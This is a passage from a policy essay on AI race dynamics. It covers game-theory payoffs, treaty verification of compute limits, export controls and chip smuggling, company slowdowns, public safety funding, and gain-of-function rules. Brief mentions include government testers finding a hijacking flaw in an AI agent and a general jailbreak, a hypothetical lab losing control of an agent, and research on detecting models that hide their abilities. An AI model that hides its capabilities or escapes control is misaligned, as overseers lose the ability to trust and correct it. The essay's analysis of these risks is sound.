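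- A state that wins the race alone gets 10.
- If both race, each gets 5 on average, because either could win.
- If both halt, each gets 4.
- A state that halts while its rival wins gets 0.
- A catastrophe costs both states 100, even if one of them had halted.

If the rival halts, racing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, where *p* is the chance that a lone racer causes a catastrophe, and halting is worth 4. Halting is therefore better once *p* exceeds (10 − 4)/(10 + 100), or about 5.5 per cent.

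A state that halts is still in danger if its rival races. If one racer creates a 20 per cent risk, the state's expected payoff from halting is −20. Whether it should race too depends on how much a second racer adds to the risk. If the risk rises to 22 per cent, the expected payoff from racing is 0.78 × 5 − 0.22 × 100, or −18.1, so the state should race. If the risk rises to 25 per cent, the payoff is −21.25, and the state should stay out even though its rival may win.

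| Risk with one racer, then two | If the rival halts | If the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, then 2.2% | Halt 4, race 7.8 | Halt −2, race 2.7 | Both race |
| 20%, then 22% | Halt 4, race −12 | Halt −20, race −18.1 | Each copies what it expects the other to do |
| 20%, then 25% | Halt 4, race −12 | Halt −20, race −21.25 | Both halt |

At a risk of 2 per cent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 2.7 each instead of 4. When the risk is 20 per cent and a second racer raises it to 22, neither wants to race alone, and a state races only because it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and it is easier to solve because each side wants to keep a promise not to race as long as the other does.

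Rival states can hold each other to limits only if both take the danger seriously. A government that puts the risk at 2 per cent will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts it at 20 per cent then does slightly better by racing too. Persuading the less worried government may do as much good as inspecting its data centres.

The less risk the two states perceive, the more assurance each needs that the other will halt. With risks of 20 and 22 per cent, a state should halt if it sees even an 11 per cent chance that the other will. With risks of 8 and 8.8 per cent, it needs to be about 57 per cent sure.

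Inspections can make a halt stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors who catch a state cheating do so early enough for the other state to rejoin the race on equal terms. At a risk of 2 per cent, cheating is worth 7.8 if inspectors miss it and 2.7 if they catch it. If they catch more than about 74 per cent of attempts, cheating is worth less on average than the 4 that a state gets by keeping the agreement.

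The results depend heavily on the assumption that losing is worth 0. A government that expects to lose 50 if its rival wins should race if the rival is racing, even when a second racer raises the risk to 25 per cent, because joining is worth −40 and halting −60. It would still prefer a joint halt, but it would fear a secret project by its rival much more.

### How a race reduces safety

In the two-state game, racing carries a fixed risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let the racers choose how careful to be. (Shulman later made the objection that a unilateral pause can waste a lead.) Their model works like this:

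1. Each team has a level of ability, which comes from chance.
2. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its ability minus *s*.
3. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which is safe with probability *s*.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI is safe, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI is safe, and 0 after a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity: at 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

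If every team knows every team's ability, the leading team chooses a safety level, *s*, of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in ability over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If it were any more careful, the second team could win by taking less care over safety and would think it worthwhile. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), *s* is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles *s* and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

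Extra teams raise the chance of disaster because they narrow the leading team's lead. If each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is complete, the average chance of disaster in the model is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. A team that knows a rival is close behind gives up most of its safety precautions. If two teams know neither their own ability nor their rival's, the chance of disaster in the same example is 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if they know both.

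This result is better read as advice on how to design inspections than as an argument against them, because the teams in the model can't agree to stop and so have no use for evidence that a rival is keeping its word. Inspections should show whether a country is obeying the limit and reveal as little as possible about how good its AI models are.

### What inspectors would check

Inspectors can start with the hardware, because it is large, expensive and made by few companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how the parts fit together. AI chips sit on circuit boards, the boards go into servers, and racks of servers form a cluster inside a data centre. An inspection system could use each level:

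1. Officials record every AI chip as it leaves the factory, and follow it to its owner.
2. They look for large data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their supporting equipment, draw about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city.
3. At each registered site, they check that the chips are doing what the owner says they are doing.
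4. They protect whistleblowers and interview staff, in case the equipment has missed something.

Checking what the chips are doing is the hardest step, because no country wants to show a rival its best model. In one method, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors then choose some intervals at random, repeat the computation on machines both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result. If the developer had lied about 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. The method can't find a training run that nobody declared, so the chips have to be counted first.

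*Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people. If two independent methods each caught half of all cheating, together they would catch 75 per cent, just enough to keep the agreement in the two-state game. But much of this technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheats, and a government could defeat several methods at once by expelling the inspectors.

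*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. It comes from Yudkowsky's institute, which wants a treaty, but it acknowledges that the monitored countries would have to give some help and that everyone would need a lot of political will. Some of the better tools, such as tamper-resistant devices that enforce rules on the chip itself, take years to develop, so an early agreement would have to rely on cruder methods like moving chips to known sites.

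### What a treaty would ban

The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to a monitored site.

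The two limits work together. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret cluster of 16 would take about five years to do 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who wanted to cheat faster would need more chips, and would be more likely to get caught.

This design draws support from one lawyer's argument that treaties succeed by banning measurable precursors of a harm rather than the harm itself. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 renounced war as a tool of national policy, and most of its signatories were at war within 15 years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 instead lists the gases that damage the ozone layer and sets dates by which countries have to stop making them. Governments can agree on what 10²⁴ means, but a treaty that banned "superintelligence" would leave them arguing over whether a particular system qualified.

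Limiting a precursor is useful only if the same amount of it keeps causing about the same harm. The gases that damage the ozone layer now will still damage it in fifty years, but a given amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. At the rate of improvement that Barnett cited, three years of progress would cut the computation needed for the same capability to a sixteenth. The 16 secret chips could then do in under four months what would otherwise take them five years.

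The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as training. It would ban work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. That makes sense, but counting chips is much less useful for enforcing limits on research, since a researcher can have a useful idea without using any. Governments would have to watch people instead, which is what Barnett feared.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* names three other weak points besides better algorithms.

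Developers are learning to train one model across several sites. A thousand hidden clusters of 16 chips could in theory reach 10²⁴ operations in two days, though slow connections would waste much of their computing power. Anyone cheating this way would have to hide 16,000 chips from the register, so good records from the factory protect against such cheating better than satellites do.

Inspectors may also struggle to tell what a chip is doing if its owner wants to mislead them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a huge number of answers and learns from the good ones. For much of that time, its chips do the same work as chips that are answering customers. A treaty that limited training but allowed ordinary use would have to define the difference, and developers would have a strong incentive to look for loopholes.

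Very capable AI could help a country cheat, for instance by finding flaws in the monitoring devices. Verification can still help despite these problems, but they mean that an agreement would need frequent revision, and that limits would be easier to maintain if governments started before the algorithms improved much further.

### Export controls and smuggling

Since 2022, the United States has tried to limit a rival's AI without the rival's consent by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Remarks by the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in November 2026 suggest that the controls have had some effect. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was the most advanced that China could buy with a licence. He thought China was probably "many years behind" in making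 its own.

The United States' large advantage in chips has produced only a modest lead in AI models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. It is hard to tell from this how well the chip controls work, because nobody knows how close China would be without them. The small lead in models limits how long the United States could pause on its own.

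Smuggling is part of the explanation. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Working together, 140,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips, according to PBS News.

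Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this in November, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using the controlled chips now need a licence if they provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are largely exempt.

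The smuggling would make a treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors would begin without knowing where a large number of chips were. But they would have a big advantage over today's customs officers, because a Chinese government that had joined the treaty could search its own territory for chips.

Better chip tracking would serve both purposes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act. The version of that act that senators introduced in 2025 would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, and a treaty could use the same feature.

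In another respect, export controls make a treaty harder. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as Chinese companies tried to build their own supply. He offered this as a sign that the American position was firm, but it also fits the old worry that a country that can't buy chips will learn to make them. As China makes more of its own chips, outsiders can count less of its supply.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

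Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI as one of the eight. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published almost the same words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints them beside the Chinese text.

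Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts still thought the steps important. Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

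Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on renting chips took effect. The table shows where each commitment from the two meetings appears.

| Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (September) | Written statements from both governments |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents (September) | Written statements from both governments |
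| AI should always remain under human control (November) | China's written account, as something Xi said |
| Humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI (November) | Bessent's interview with the television channel CNBC |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention military AI, and Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included Bessent's version. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

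It would also be very hard to verify. An inspector can count chips, but the same weapon can run with or without a person approving each strike, and a government could switch between the two with a software update. Bessent said that competition between the two countries wouldn't affect the agreement, but he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

None of these commitments limits what either country may build. The incident channel could still bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which helps in the two-state game. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an agent and Beijing told Washington how it happened, American officials would have better evidence of the danger than any speech could provide. But the report would also reveal how capable the Chinese system was, and each side may prefer to keep such information secret.

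Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the United States and China need to go much further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

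This is a reasonable way to deal with an assurance problem, because a pause that requires sacrifice is better evidence of a government's intentions than a promise. Shulman's objection still applies if the talks take a long time, since each month of waiting reduces the lead.

### Companies that slow down alone

Amodei rejects a pause but wants companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes a law with speed limits and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

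Anthropic's most prominent step is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

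A six-week delay may be substantial for Anthropic and still make almost no difference to the world. According to the AI Futures Project's model, it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of its length. The staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the postponed run will benefit from those improvements. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

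He expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help build its successors. The wait slows the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that a law might start with 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
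|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from wide ranges, and they assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. A voluntary experiment may not cover the whole period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a sensible driver would stop the car, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from dangerous ones, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

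Anthropic is sacrificing more than the two or three days of delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could matter more than the delay because it changes how researchers spend their time.

Amodei's larger hope is that other companies will copy good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says the companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but warns that Anthropic influences its competitors most when it is ahead, and that staying ahead encourages them to race towards superintelligence too.

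Independent evaluation may already be spreading among AI companies. Anthropic promised in September to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and has begun working with them. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry. These evaluators could do for companies some of what inspectors would do for states, because they could check from the inside whether a promised delay is real, which a rival can't do. But a company could trust a competitor's evaluators only if they were free to report what they find.

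### Limits that companies agree on

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to an agreement. The Next Web reported that they want laboratories to accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

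An agreement like this needs a number that every company measures in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity accounts for better algorithms, because a company with more efficient algorithms reaches the limit with less computing power.

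Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity is easy to game. Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable, so a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is probably the most serious, because companies would obey the limit and still undermine it by putting their money into the part of training it doesn't cover. A combination of measures might work better, and Kaplan's offer to collaborate suggests he doesn't consider the idea hopeless. But two companies with excellent technical staff, both of which say they want to slow down, don't yet agree on what to measure.

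American law may also make it harder for rivals to agree on limits. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law generally lets a company hold back its own product for any reason. It treats competitors who agree to hold back together much more harshly, because customers then have no alternative. The agreed limits that OpenAI proposes are therefore more open to legal challenge than Anthropic's delay, which is fairly safe.

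A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to limits. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. AI companies could try to distinguish their case, for example by limiting an agreement to shared safety tests, but a joint decision to release weaker models would look a lot like the conduct the law forbids.

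Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can talk to each other about safety, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Governments have allowed supervised cooperation before. During COVID-19, American officials used a defence law to let competing medical suppliers coordinate without breaking antitrust rules.

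The companies' behaviour is the best evidence on how far they can get without government. They have taken small steps alone, and for larger ones they ask for a law, a waiver or an agreement that nobody has signed. This fits the two-state game, in which a player who wants a joint halt still has reason to keep racing until it can trust the others. But companies may also call for limits they don't expect to face because it gains them goodwill. One way to tell these explanations apart is to see whether the companies support a specific bill whose limits would cost them money.

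A law that slowed every American developer would remove the antitrust problem and let officials see figures that companies won't show their rivals. But it would not bind developers in China, so the length of any slowdown would still depend on the American lead or an agreement with Beijing.

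## What public money buys

A government can fund safety research without banning anything or getting a rival to agree. The sceptic in the 2019 forum exchange doubted that even this would work, because officials can't easily tell useful safety research from research that is about safety in name only.

### Choosing the projects

The questioner mentioned one possible reply, that a government can fund plenty of pointless research as long as it also funds some that is useful. Suppose a fund receives 800 applications for £450,000 each, of which 80 are useful, and can afford 60. Choosing at random would pick about six useful projects. A panel twice as good as chance would pick 12, and each would in effect cost £2.25 million, because the fund would also be paying for 48 useless ones.

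On these figures, poor judgement makes useful research expensive but still obtainable. The calculation leaves out any harm the useless projects might do. For example, a regulator might conclude that a dangerous model was safe because of a method that looked convincing but didn't work.

The numbers of applications and grants in this example come from a real fund. *The Alignment Project*, from the AI Security Institute, describes a first round that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that over 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the money.

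The institute asked experts, as the respondent had recommended in 2019. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names three of the advisers: Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, who have both won the Turing Award, and Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board.

Experts can judge the proposals better than officials, but in a small field they often have an interest in the result. One of the grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, a fifth of the fund, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Science funders normally keep advisers out of decisions about their own organisations. That protects individual awards, but it doesn't help if most of the panel favours the same few methods.

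### When a funder changes its mind

The questioner had more faith in DARPA, which cancels most of the projects it starts. Britain set up its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on a similar model, and ARIA's chief executive used to work at DARPA. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that set out to use AI in physical systems, such as power grids, with mathematical guarantees of safety.

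ARIA has since dropped two parts of the plan. It had intended to fund a single team to develop specialised AI systems, with a budget of £18 million according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), but it abandoned this in late 2025. It then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

The programme's managers explained that AI had advanced faster than they had projected. They had hoped that dangerous AI might not become openly available, but concluded that they were wrong. Measurements by the AI Security Institute support that conclusion. Its staff found that two recent models with downloadable weights were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

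ARIA, a public funder, stated an assumption, noticed that it had failed and moved the money, which is more than the questioner expected of most governments. It cancelled future rounds but let the existing projects on physical systems run to their scheduled end. It hasn't yet shown that it can compare competing alignment projects and stop the worst ones.

Its new goal is also easier to judge. The researchers want AI to produce software together with a proof that the software meets its specification, and a computer can check the proof. This is the kind of clear target the questioner thought DARPA would need. It is clear because people can write down much of what secure software has to do. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for a superintelligence that pursues what people want. Some of the work could still help prevent loss of control, since one aim is to contain AI agents.

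### How much governments spend

Britain's science ministry planned to give AISI about 0.4 per cent of its research budget over the four years to 2030, enough to maintain its existing work (DSIT, 2025). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a large increase in October. The American equivalent, a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

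The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for research at American universities, and NSF's *Super Intelligence* calls it a major federal funder of work on AI. Many grants serve several purposes, so it is hard to say how much of this funding goes to safety research. The table therefore includes only one set of grants that NSF announced specifically for safe AI.

| Recipient | Money | What it includes |
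|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year, plus the £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Contributions from AISI, ARIA, other governments, companies and charities |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Tools for proving software correct, and cybersecurity |
| NIST's AI centre | $10 million a year | Tests of AI models, and standards |
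| NSF grants for safe AI | $10.9 million, announced in 2023 | Some charity money |

The American figure depends on what people count. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) also gives $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, start from $11 million and request $28 million for 2027. The think tank IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to make the centre permanent by law, thinks it needs nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

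Company spending on safety is much harder to establish, because leading developers don't usually publish a safety budget and any total would depend on what counts as safety work. Teaching a model to follow instructions may count, for example, but it also makes the model easier to sell.

AI companies spend far more in total than any government budgets for AI safety. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. AISI's £66 million budget (about $89 million) would have covered less than two and a half days of this spending. If OpenAI devoted 1 per cent of it to safety, that would be $134 million over a full year at the same rate, more than AISI's budget. The actual share could be well above or below 1 per cent.

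A company's public promise doesn't guarantee that safety research will get the promised resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported that the team, which OpenAI had by then broken up, had never received anything close to that amount.

The British government also funds work on other existential risks. The October package included £165 million for biosecurity, more than the new money for AISI. The biosecurity money will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, better surveillance and medical countermeasures. Someone who doubts that officials can choose alignment research well might reasonably prefer biosecurity spending, because a trial can show whether a vaccine works.

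### What the money changed

A public grant achieves little if somebody else would have paid for the same work. ARIA tries to deal with this in advance. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI* that its programmes should seek something unlikely to happen without the agency's help. Anyone judging a programme afterwards has to guess what would have happened without it.

AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which DSIT describes as an international reference point. Similar software would have existed anyway. METR, for example, had built its own before it moved to Inspect. But without Inspect, more groups would probably have kept separate tools, and their results would have been harder to compare. Inspect has changed how evaluators work, but that doesn't show that any developer has made a safer model because of it.

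The best evidence that developers changed something comes from government testers who attack their products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the NIST centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because government testers had found a general jailbreak.

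These accounts come from the companies themselves, which also hire private testers who might have found the same faults. Government staff are harder to replace when the danger is a biological weapon, because the state holds secret information that companies can't easily get. All these repairs concern misuse or ordinary security, so they give little reason to think that public research has reduced misalignment.

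It is too early to judge most of the Alignment Project, but some of its grants can't have made much difference to whether the work happened. One recipient, LawZero, had raised about $30 million from charities by the time it launched in 2025, so even the largest possible grant, £1 million, would have added less than 5 per cent. The money might be better spent on a mathematician who had never worked on alignment and had no other backer, if the panel could recognise a good proposal from someone outside the field.

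New fields also need steady funding. Griffin expected a second round of grants in summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still expected to offer other academic grants.

### Officials who can judge for themselves

The 2019 objection depends on officials remaining ignorant about AI. The questioner acknowledged that more competent governments would change the conclusion, and a government can become more competent by hiring people who understand AI. Their salaries may be worth paying even if none of their research succeeds.

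Britain has gone furthest in this direction. The technical staff of its AI Security Institute (AISI) include people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and AISI says they have priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. By 2026 they had tested more than 30 advanced models. When newer Claude models behaved better in simulated attacks, AISI's researchers could dispute Anthropic's explanation. Without them, ministers would have had only the company's account. The EU's much smaller evaluation unit gives European officials some of the same ability.

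Expert staff can also tell ministers things that no company has asked them to say. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) gives the assessment of AISI's directors. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that present safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors also said they were highly uncertain. Officials who had to rely on AI companies or campaigners would find it hard to reach such a view independently.

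Other governments can share the benefit. Burnham has offered them AISI's expertise (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If countries ever agree to limit AI, they will need inspectors who can tell when a developer is misleading them, and training these inspectors takes years.

But money alone can't get those experts access to the models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate in June 2026 in which a minister said that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release. Another speaker said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who wasn't an American citizen. If the US government can do that, Britain could lose much of the value of its spending at short notice.

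The American centre shows how quickly a government can also lose expertise. Its director was out within days of being hired in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre then stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News notes that some people hope this will bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. If that happens, a larger budget won't give the public better information.

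### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more useful, which brings more money into the race to build it. The standard example is training AI on people's ratings, which Belrose counts as progress on alignment. This training also helped OpenAI turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT.

Governments sometimes present this effect as an advantage. The UK government said when it launched the Alignment Project that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. Gates and Szakal justify the larger budget for NIST's centre partly as a way to accelerate AI innovation and secure American dominance. Someone who thinks the race is the main danger could see that as a reason to oppose the increase.

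Supporters can reply that a small public programme adds proportionally far more to safety than to capabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies spend $50 billion a year on making AI more capable and $500 million on making it safer. If a government then spends $100 million on safety research, and half the benefit goes to capabilities, it increases the effort on capabilities by 0.1 per cent and the effort on safety by 10 per cent.

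This reply is weaker if a few ideas matter out of proportion to their cost, as the method behind ChatGPT did. A funder can reduce the danger by choosing work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as finding ways to detect when a model hides its abilities. The public is then also less likely to pay for something a company would have funded anyway. But companies will have less reason to use the results unless a law requires them to.

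## Do warnings move governments?

Many supporters of AI policy expect governments to act once the danger becomes visible. Soares wrote in October 2022 that COVID-19 had already tested this expectation, because the pandemic had not stopped governments from funding experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The United States has since banned federal funding for such experiments, and AI has had its own warning shot.

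### Pathogen research after COVID-19

American officials had restricted this research before the pandemic. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The first Trump administration lifted the pause in 2017 and had a panel of health officials review the riskiest proposals. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all go ahead unchanged.

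One of Soares's readers asked in 2022 whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within the next year would change his view, but none came that soon. The Biden administration published a broader review policy in May 2024 that was due to take effect a year later. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it the day before it was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

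Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" while officials wrote a permanent policy, and it set deadlines.

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the rules on screening synthetic DNA | 3 August 2025 | Officials missed it |
| Write a new policy on dangerous research | 2 September 2025 | The policy came out on 28 July 2026 |
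| Plan how to control research without federal funding, and propose any law this needs | 1 November 2025 | In July 2026 a working group had still to explore the options |

In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of gain-of-function research, suspended more than 40 awards, but almost none concerned viruses. Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organisation, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime critic of gain-of-function research, accused the staff in charge of virology of having "simply nullified" the suspension order by not reporting their own projects. He thought dozens of experiments on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses belonged on the list. If he is right, the administration couldn't get its own agency to carry out the order.

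The permanent policy arrived almost eleven months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as a germ that spreads more easily or resists vaccines, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent board has to review experiments that might fall under the ban. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. (He is the director of NIH.)

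The policy has large gaps. It acknowledges that only a new law could stop all such research in the United States, because the policy doesn't bind laboratories that take no federal money. Soares had wanted a worldwide ban, but the policy can only encourage other countries to stop. It also mostly exempts work done purely on computers, including the design of new pathogens. The White House will instead convene a group to follow what AI makes possible in biology.

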